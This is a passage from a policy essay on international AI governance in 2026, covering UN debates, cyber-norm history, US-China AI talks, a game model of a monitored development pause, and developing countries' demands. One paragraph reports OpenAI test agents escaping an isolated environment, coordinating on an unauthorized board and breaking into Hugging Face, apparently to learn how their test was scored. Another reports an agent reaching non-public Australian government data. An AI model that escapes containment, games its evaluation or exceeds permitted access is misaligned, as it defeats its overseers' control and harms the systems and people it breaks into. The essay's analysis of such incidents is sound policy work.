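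Russia wanted each government to decide on its own controls, and international talks to be limited to states acting by consensus. Britain was closer to France. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to the G20's work when Britain chairs the group in 2027, aiming for a single set of global safety standards. Before the General Assembly met, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, without the support of the United States or China.

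The heads of two leading American AI companies were more favourable to international rules than their government was. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for dangerous models. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for shared standards and rapid reporting of AI incidents. These requests suggest that American industry is not united against restraint, although Jensen Huang of Nvidia called fears about AI overblown. They do not prove that restraint would require little sacrifice, and Just Security suspects that large companies ask for regulation partly because it would strengthen their position and raise their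 competitors' costs.

### The record on cyber rules

Governments have negotiated over cyber operations for more than 25 years, and a few states have held much of the offensive capability throughout. If the sceptics are right about leading states, we would expect them to have accepted rules that required little of them and avoided those that limited their operations.

Russia brought the subject of information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly later created a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, small panels of officials that could report only by consensus. The first, with 15 members, failed to agree in 2005. A later group accepted in 2013 that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of 20, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under two of them, states should not damage infrastructure that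 provides services to the public or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The next group ended without agreement in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applied.

In 2018 the Assembly set up two parallel processes. The United States sponsored another expert group, and Russia sponsored an Open-Ended Working Group that every UN member could join. Both produced consensus reports in 2021. A second working group ran until July 2025, when its members agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which is also open to all states and decides by consensus. By then participation had grown from 15 governments to potentially all 193, but the norms were still voluntary.

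Capable states could accept these norms because they gave up little by doing so. The norms do not forbid espionage, and nobody inspects a state's cyber forces for compliance. The norms also give governments an agreed standard to cite when publicly blaming an attacker. Their effect on behaviour is harder to see. In December 2015, months after the experts had agreed on the norm about infrastructure, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

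In *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former head of the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gave three reasons why he expected binding limits on cyber operations to fail. First, the United States wanted to protect networks, while Russia and China also wanted to control what people said on them and regarded American support for tools that evade censorship as hostile. Second, the United States would have to give up too much. To get restraint from others, it might have to limit its own spying and cyber operations, and police private Americans who attacked foreign computers. Third, compliance would be hard to verify. An attacker can route an operation through other countries or leave it to supposedly independent hackers, so a government could not be confident that others were keeping their promises and would have little reason to keep its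 own.

Goldsmith's forecast has held up well for limits on states, but capability alone does not explain the pattern. Russia has some of the world's most capable state hackers, yet it has asked for a binding treaty for years. Western governments replied that existing law applied, and they suspected that such a treaty would help governments censor. Russia may have expected to benefit from the provisions that helped censorship while ignoring the rest. Whatever Russia's motive, its request shows that some powerful states will support binding rules whose terms suit them.

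States have also made binding law against cybercrime. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention that requires its parties to criminalize hacking and help one another with evidence. It is an anti-misuse rule and does not restrict the operations of armies and intelligence agencies. That omission supports the sceptics' case against restraint rules, but the convention counts against any broader claim that binding rules on digital technology are impossible.

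Verification may be easier for AI than it was for cyber operations, because satellite images can reveal the size of a large data centre, as they did at Horinger, but not the size of a state's malware stockpile. A limit on very large training sites would therefore be easier to check than a ban on cyber weapons. But satellites cannot show which model is running inside a data centre, so rules on what a model may do would still raise Goldsmith's problem.

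### Leading states are exposed too

The main objection to the sceptics is that being ahead does not make a state safe. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no country could contain the risks of frontier AI alone, and he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. A leading state may even have more to lose, because more of its economy depends on computers that an attacker could reach. In the bargaining model, a treaty that reduced these dangers would have a lower net cost for H.

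Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the objection less hypothetical. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents Barrot's account of why France called the Council meeting. The account begins with an attack between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share models. Barrot says they were looking for the answers to their test, but an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

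When American agents attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with an AI model from China, the other leading state. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Council that comparable American tools were more restricted. This complicates the case for restraint, because limits on a model's cyber skills can hamper defenders.

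The other incident happened in June but became public only on the day of the Council meeting. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website and reached non-public information. The Center on International Cooperation identifies the target as a database of health statistics. The voluntary cyber norms help little in such a case because they mainly concern what states do or knowingly allow, and nothing Albanese disclosed suggested that the American government had known about the agent.

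Both incidents are stronger evidence that frontier developers need better controls than that the United States needs a treaty. OpenAI is an American company, so American law could require it to isolate its agents properly. France and Australia cannot regulate OpenAI's laboratories in California, which gives them a much stronger reason to want international rules. An accident in which a Chinese developer's agents attacked American hospitals would be a better test of the objection, because the United States could not prevent a repeat through domestic law.

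Neither incident visibly changed a leading state's position on binding rules. Kratsios rejected global governance in September 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, and again a year later, after it. The United States did reach a narrow deal with China on AI incidents around the time of the Assembly, so the attack may have made both governments more willing to share information. The Australian case became public too late to influence the speeches of 23 September, but there was still little sign of change two months later. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November Fu again asked for the UN to be the main channel and warned against "erecting technological barriers". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that at the same debate the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,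 was still asking states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and independent oversight.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House expects rapid progress only when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great to ignore. It says this could happen if, for example, AI failures froze financial markets or autonomous weapons provoked a deadly response. In such a crisis, governments would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and coordination would start to look like a solution. Chatham House cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008 as precedents. In both cases, experts had understood the risks for years, but governments acted only after a disaster.

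Leicht makes a similar forecast but expects many small agreements, each responding to a particular danger. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the largest fleets once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country. The United States, China and Russia supported that deal, but it did not last. Leicht and Chatham House conclude that governments should prepare proposals now, because leaders in a crisis will have no time to design good ones.

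The precedents support a weaker conclusion than Chatham House draws. Within five months of Chernobyl, states adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. Neither limited what kind of reactor a country could build. After 2008, regulators agreed on tougher capital standards for banks, but these were not a treaty, and each country had to put them into its own law. Crises seem to produce duties to report and prepare more readily than binding limits on powerful states, and the US–China deal on AI incidents fits that pattern.

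States have sometimes agreed to binding rules without a disaster. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and in 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Leading states gave up little by agreeing to these bans. They gave up much more under the naval treaty, but by then the arms race had become a burden. These cases suggest that how much states must give up matters more than whether a disaster has happened. A crisis can change how much they stand to lose, and so can a race that becomes too expensive.

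The crisis-first argument is also hard to test unless its supporters say in advance what counts as a crisis. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths, and no binding rule followed. Supporters can say it was too small, but they could say the same after every incident that fails to produce a treaty. A fair threshold might be an AI failure that kills hundreds of people or shuts down a country's payment system for a week. If that happened and two years later the leading states had accepted nothing beyond new reporting duties, it would count against the idea that a crisis ends the deadlock. That result would still partly fit Chatham House's view, since it warns that crises do not reliably produce good governance. Its claim that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis would be weakened more if the United States and China accepted a binding, verified limit on their most advanced models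 before any such disaster.

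## The view that agreement among the most capable states must come first

A binding limit on the most advanced models would need the consent of very few governments. If every UN member except the United States and China accepted a ceiling on large training runs, the treaty would bind 191 states, hardly any of which could reach the ceiling. Supporters of a small deal conclude that the United States and China should agree on terms before other states join.

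### Why start with two states

The bargaining model also supports this order. H loses 1 from the package with L while its rival is free to race, but gains 3 once the rival has accepted limits. An agreement between the leaders could therefore make a bargain with everyone else worthwhile for them.

Agreements with fewer parties are also easier to monitor. If every state watches every other, two states form one pair, ten form 45, and the 193 members of the UN form 18,528. A shared inspectorate would spare most states from watching one another, but somebody still has to respond to a violation. In a two-state deal, that is plainly the other state, whereas each member of a large treaty can hope that others will take on the burden of retaliating.

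Even a small group of states can take a long time to agree. Fearon's war of attrition model implies that the longest standoffs should occur between states of similar strength, and the United States and China are closer to each other in AI capability than either is to any other state.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China took a modest step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two passages are nearly identical, except in what they call the dialogue and when they schedule the next exchange. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur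 "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026".

The difference in names is probably harmless. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it. But researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an "SI" channel did not cover it.

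China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations just before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit also dealt with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Holding these talks together gives the two states an easy opportunity to link AI to trade, though neither article's passage on AI describes the AI channel as conditional on trade.

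The texts leave most practical questions open. Public statements do not identify who will staff the channel or what will follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, added that the two sides had yet to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. Either government could therefore stay silent about an event like the Hugging Face attack without clearly breaking its word.

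Even a loosely defined communication channel between states could help after an accident. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Washington would have good reason to tell Beijing quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar purpose. Such a channel would not help with a secret training run, because the state responsible would not report it.

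It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks (Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). On 10 November he said that the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The talks around the summit may have been the exchange, but five days after the summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's column for the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next round as due in November.

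Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent announced that they had made one AI commitment, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and it does not limit the models that either country may build.

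The same week showed how far apart the two governments remain. At the summit, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. Bessent told reporters that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

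### A game between a leader and a follower

Unlike a dialogue, a pause in development would need a great deal of monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when two rivals would both accept a pause. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower stop improving their most advanced AI systems but continue safety research. Each is tempted to resume development in secret.

The payoffs combine survival, control of the technology and cost. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control a further 4, which the two states expect to share equally unless one cheats successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

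| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 2.5.

To escape this, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, which Gan measures by how many findings per month it would produce against a cheater. If the follower refuses, the states race. If it accepts, each state pays 27 times the monthly rate in advance, and then they decide separately whether to pause or cheat. If monitors expose a cheater in time, the other state restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would bring only 0.6. If the monitors find nothing in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

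Suppose monitors catch a cheater in time with probability *q*. The average payoff from cheating is then 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so each state prefers to comply once *q* reaches about 32%. If the other side has 12 months to respond, reaching that probability takes about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. Monitoring at that rate reduces each state's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing.

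Neither state will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 it gains from replacing the race with a pause, which limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month. If deterrence needs more than that, the leader has no pause worth proposing, and the follower would refuse one. When the stakes are unequal, one state reaches its limit at a lower level of monitoring. If the leader expects 55% of the control instead of half, the follower's gain from a pause falls to 1.44 and the leader's rises to 1.56, so the follower is the first to refuse. If the leader expects only 45%, it refuses first.

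### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

The 12-month figure depends on Gan's assumptions about how the follower catches up. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries continue to install chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster.

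| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, even though the visible gap between their models has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the pause stops being worthwhile earlier, at month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research makes the pause more valuable and can extend it to month 25.5.

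In this model, a deal is easier to enforce when the follower has less compute than the leader, as China now does relative to the United States. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither side would buy at Gan's baseline price. Tighter chip restrictions could add to the time available for a response, but they could also make China less willing to accept a freeze that preserves the American lead.

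The dates are illustrations because Gan had no evidence for setting the values of survival and control. The deterrence standard is weaker than many governments would accept. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each state about 5.2, for a gain of 1.5. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Even with good monitoring, a race remains possible because each state will race if it expects the other to.

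Greater danger can make the agreement harder to enforce. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible. Rising monitoring costs then end the agreement at month 10.4.

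### Entering the agreement

Gan treats monitoring as something that states can buy by the unit. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes equipment that might provide it. A flexHEG is a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that can prove what the chip has done or restrict what it does next. Rivals would have to trust the design, supervise the factories and keep track of powerful chips without the device before they could rely on chips that had it.

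Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply one of a chip's two guarantee processors, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most practical with very few blocs, ideally two, which is a technical argument for starting with a small group. They also propose detailed tests on a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000, and a more than 99% chance for a batch of 5,000. This method is therefore better at detecting a large secret programme than a few altered chips.

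For Aarne and Petrie, joining an agreement depends on equipment that both sides trust, while in Gan's game it depends on whether each side gains more than it gives up. Both conditions seem necessary. The second may be harder to meet for a leader that expects to win a race. If Gan's leader expected 90% of the control from racing but only half under the agreement, it would gain 0.54 from a pause. That is too little to make up for the burden of monitoring, so the leader would refuse unless the follower offered concessions.

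Such concessions can weaken the agreement they are meant to secure. In Gan's original example, suppose the follower transfers 0.1 to the leader for as long as both comply. The follower then gains less from complying and has more reason to cheat, so the pause stops being worthwhile at about month 11.6 instead of month 18.9. The follower would do better to offer to slow the growth of its own compute, which would reassure the leader directly by giving it more time to respond. Gan calculates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch up.

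### States outside the deal

A channel between two governments excludes some of the countries most likely to need it. The September texts provide for alerts between Washington and Beijing but not to Paris or Canberra, although the summer's two OpenAI incidents affected France and Australia. Developing countries have older complaints about exclusion. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice, because people everywhere would bear the consequences of unsafe models. China's position is especially awkward because its ambassador criticized exclusive blocs at the Security Council the same week it made a bilateral deal.

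This lack of legitimacy matters more for some rules than for others. The United States and China do not need Fiji's approval to limit their own training runs, and such limits would probably make Fiji safer. But the two countries would have a much weaker claim to decide which chips Fiji may buy.

A two-state deal would also have practical gaps. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever agreement its developer's government later signs. Chinese companies rent compute abroad, so inspectors who counted chips only in China and the United States would miss some of it. Other countries could also catch up during a long pause, because the frontier would stop moving. Any outsider with the resources of Gan's follower could reach it in 12 months, well before a three-year pause ended. No middle power has such resources now, but several years would give one time to acquire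 them.

The most serious objection is that the two leading states might act like a cartel, whose members agree to limit their own output and keep competitors out. The two states could freeze a ranking that puts them on top, then deny latecomers the chips they would need to catch up. Gan's payoffs show why this could appeal to them, because a pause preserves each state's share of control and the model has no third state to claim any. The nuclear powers have had a comparable shared interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Outsiders cut off from chips might sign a treaty that left them worse off than before, as L did in the bargaining model.

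There is little sign of such a cartel yet. The United States aimed its latest chip restrictions at China, its supposed partner. Both countries still court outsiders with their technology, so a latecomer can use an offer from one to bargain with the other. The danger would grow if relations between the two improved, because the trust that makes a pause possible would also make collusion easier. Aarne and Petrie's paired processors have the same weakness. Each bloc would stop the other from exploiting a hidden back door, but outsiders could trust the chip only if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

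Proposed rules differ in whom they would constrain. A ceiling on the compute in a single training run would mostly affect American and Chinese developers. A rule that reserved large data centres for their existing owners would stop newcomers without slowing the leaders. Many proposals would be harder to classify. For example, the risk of theft might justify a licence that required expensive security, but that requirement might also exclude every developer outside the two leading countries.

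### How membership could widen

Supporters of a small deal reply that other states can join later, and the history of the Limited Test Ban Treaty partly supports them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in 1963, and more than 100 other governments signed within months. Most of those governments had no nuclear weapons to test, however, so they gave up little by signing. France and China, whose restraint would have mattered most, wanted to develop their own weapons. They stayed out and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

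An AI agreement is more likely to gain members if its founders need help from states outside it. The founders could need local cooperation to close the gaps left by open models and rented compute. Outsiders would also need a reason to join beyond fear of losing access to chips. The founders could offer them incident alerts, safety research and help securing their networks, and would give up little by doing so compared with limiting their own models.

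The founders would have to settle the terms of entry early, because once they had secured a favourable freeze, they would have less reason to share its benefits. A vague promise to admit others later would therefore suffer from the commitment problem. A promise to open membership on a fixed date, with the same compute ceiling for new members and founders, would be more believable. Outsiders would also need a way to check on the founders. Aarne and Petrie suggest that independent security researchers be able to obtain randomly chosen chips and try to break their security. If laboratories in Brazil or Kenya could do this, their governments would depend less on assurances from Washington and Beijing.

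The September texts on AI contain no procedure for admitting a third state. The incident channel would be the easiest part to open to others, because sharing a warning does not require either leading state to limit its models. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives the two governments an early opportunity to extend alerts to the countries that their companies' AI agents might attack.

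## The view that developing countries need a say and capacity of their own

If the United States and China opened their incident channel to everyone, Kenya might learn promptly that an American company's agents had attacked its hospitals, but it would still have no say in what tests those agents must pass before anyone runs them. Many governments and researchers argue that states affected by AI should help write its rules and be able to build and govern the technology themselves. They think paying a country to accept rules made by others is not enough, even if the payment is generous.

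Part of their case is that many developing countries have been left out so far. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no place in any of seven major AI governance initiatives, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Most of the 118 are in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

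Developing countries that are absent from negotiations lose influence over the agenda as well as the terms. A state that joins after others have chosen the agenda can bargain only over what it gets in return for signing. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, criticized the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain had just hosted, for concentrating on misuse and loss of control. They thought biased facial recognition, badly paid data labelling and the unequal spread of AI's economic gains were more urgent. These problems are especially serious in low- and middle-income countries, where 6.7 billion people live.

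In the bargaining model, capacity also has an advantage over money for L, because H can stop paying L but cannot take back the skills of engineers it has trained. Training therefore reduces L's risk from H breaking its commitment, but it also gives H less leverage if L stops prosecuting hackers. The two could divide the risk by proceeding in stages, with H providing each round of training after a round of compliance by L.

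The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organization of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries may come to rely on foreign AI systems, including some that foreign companies have trained on those countries' own data. It called for *benefit sharing*, meaning deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's gains through resources, model access or money. It also said that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone. Sharing benefits with a state does not necessarily give it influence over those rules.

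### What governments asked for in September 2026

AI has become a common subject at the General Assembly. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the September 2026 debate, said 128 delegations had raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

Pakistan took a middle position on slowing frontier development. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) explains his concern that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control access to the technology. Dar was describing the cartel problem as an outsider. His condition would not rule out a ceiling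 on training runs if it applied equally to the leaders and left others free to build below it.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI would affect every state and therefore needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made a similar demand at the Security Council. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed UN fund for building capacity. She and South Africa's foreign minister both linked AI to their countries' minerals. Bangladesh's prime minister focused on capacity, asking for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

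India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. He wanted room for India to follow its own priorities, whereas Mottley wanted common rules that small states such as Barbados could influence. A global licence for large models might therefore satisfy Barbados, if it had a vote on the terms, but not India.

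Nigeria and Argentina were warier of regulation, for different reasons. Delivering President Tinubu's speech, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health, schools and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to government control itself. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents, and to offer them tax incentives. An agreement that paid for Nigerian clinics and data centres might overcome Nigeria's objection, but would do little to address Argentina's. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI, nearly the opposite of what Milei wants.

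Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would sign, since calling for a convention doesn't commit it to anything. But they do show that developing countries don't all want the same thing.

### Four types of developing state

Cai and Guan sort states into four types by capability, meaning what a state can do, and orientation, meaning what it wants AI governance to achieve. They infer orientation from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation.

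| Type | Main examples | Usual priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most members of the African Union | Using AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Adapting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Technological and regulatory autonomy |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Working through regional and multilateral bodies |

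The September speeches fit this scheme fairly well. India asked for autonomy, and Nigeria put development first. Barbados belongs to a group that relies heavily on rules drafted by UNESCO or regional organizations, though small states can have unusual influence inside such bodies. Barbados was due to host a meeting of the UN's scientific panel in November, and the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the next Global Dialogue.

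The scheme is less convincing where it groups a whole region together. Singapore and Laos both belong to ASEAN but have very different capabilities. Cai and Guan also treat capability as the main explanation, because it limits a government's choices, and expect ideology to matter within those limits. Milei's position seems to owe more to his beliefs about markets than to how many data centres Argentina has, and a different president could reverse it even if the country's supply of chips stayed the same.

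Cai and Guan expect countries in the Global South to cooperate loosely on particular problems, such as affordable compute, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They do not expect the Global South to become a third pole beside the United States and China soon. These problems all concern capacity, and cooperation on them would not limit what a leading state may build, so a coalition formed around them might not hold together in talks about such limits.

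### The first Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organizations also took part. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September.

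*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), describes agreement emerging in four areas. The first was that AI could help development if governments weighed its risks and built capacity as well as access. The second was that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions were determining which countries could develop, govern and benefit from AI. The third was that governments should protect human rights, especially those of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth was that no government, company or institution could govern AI alone, and that the UN was a distinctive place to bring them together.

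The first two points largely follow the developing countries' case. The third makes the participants sound more united than they were. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's did not mention human rights either, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries.

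The same analysis finds little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace and security. It treats access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on that access, as the only theme that could produce commitments. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the scientific panel's preliminary report and the discussions did acknowledge that AI's abilities were improving faster than methods of managing the risks. But delegates agreed more readily that this gap existed than on who should close it.

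Costa Rica suggested that states make their rules minimally compatible by 2027, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) develops the idea. States would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories and documents, ways to exchange incident reports, and tests that work in several languages. Kenya, for example, could then use a safety test that Brazil had already run instead of paying for its own. States could adopt the plan without permission from the United States or China, though it would not bind either country.

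### The November vote

The Dialogue ended without a vote, but the General Assembly's Second Committee voted on AI governance in November. The committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The UN announced the result on 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

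Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The 13-point text excluded military AI. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and development, supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and called on states to respect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a defence of countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

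Little in that outline looks objectionable, and the opponents mostly objected to other things. The United States said the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches over others. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Britain complained of a lack of consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything.

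The known votes only partly follow capacity. Most of the opponents that EconoTimes names are rich countries with strong AI or research sectors, including Japan, Switzerland and Norway. But Paraguay, which has no frontier developer to protect, also voted no. Russia, the sponsor, is weak in frontier AI but very capable in cyber operations. Mills describes the vote as a contest between Western governments and a China-led push for universal rules. If so, the two leading AI states were on opposite sides, and alignment between governments explains the votes better than capacity does.

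The vote was also a weak result for a text that its sponsors presented as the developing world's cause. The Group of 77 has 134 members. Russia, Belarus and Mexico supported the draft but do not belong to the group, so at most 76 of its members could have voted yes, and at least 58 did not. Texts that suit developing countries can win far more votes. The same committee approved a draft on trade and development by 134 votes to three.

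Mexico voted yes but asked other states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The draft was supposed to help states like Zambia, but the right to attend does little for a government that cannot pay for the flights or spare the officials.

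Earlier UN votes on AI were less divided. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the 40-member panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, as AP (2026) reported. Many governments evidently support a UN role but not every text about it. The November draft probably lost some votes because Russia sponsored it, though how many could be judged only if a less divisive sponsor, such as Brazil or Kenya, proposed a similar text.

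### China's offer

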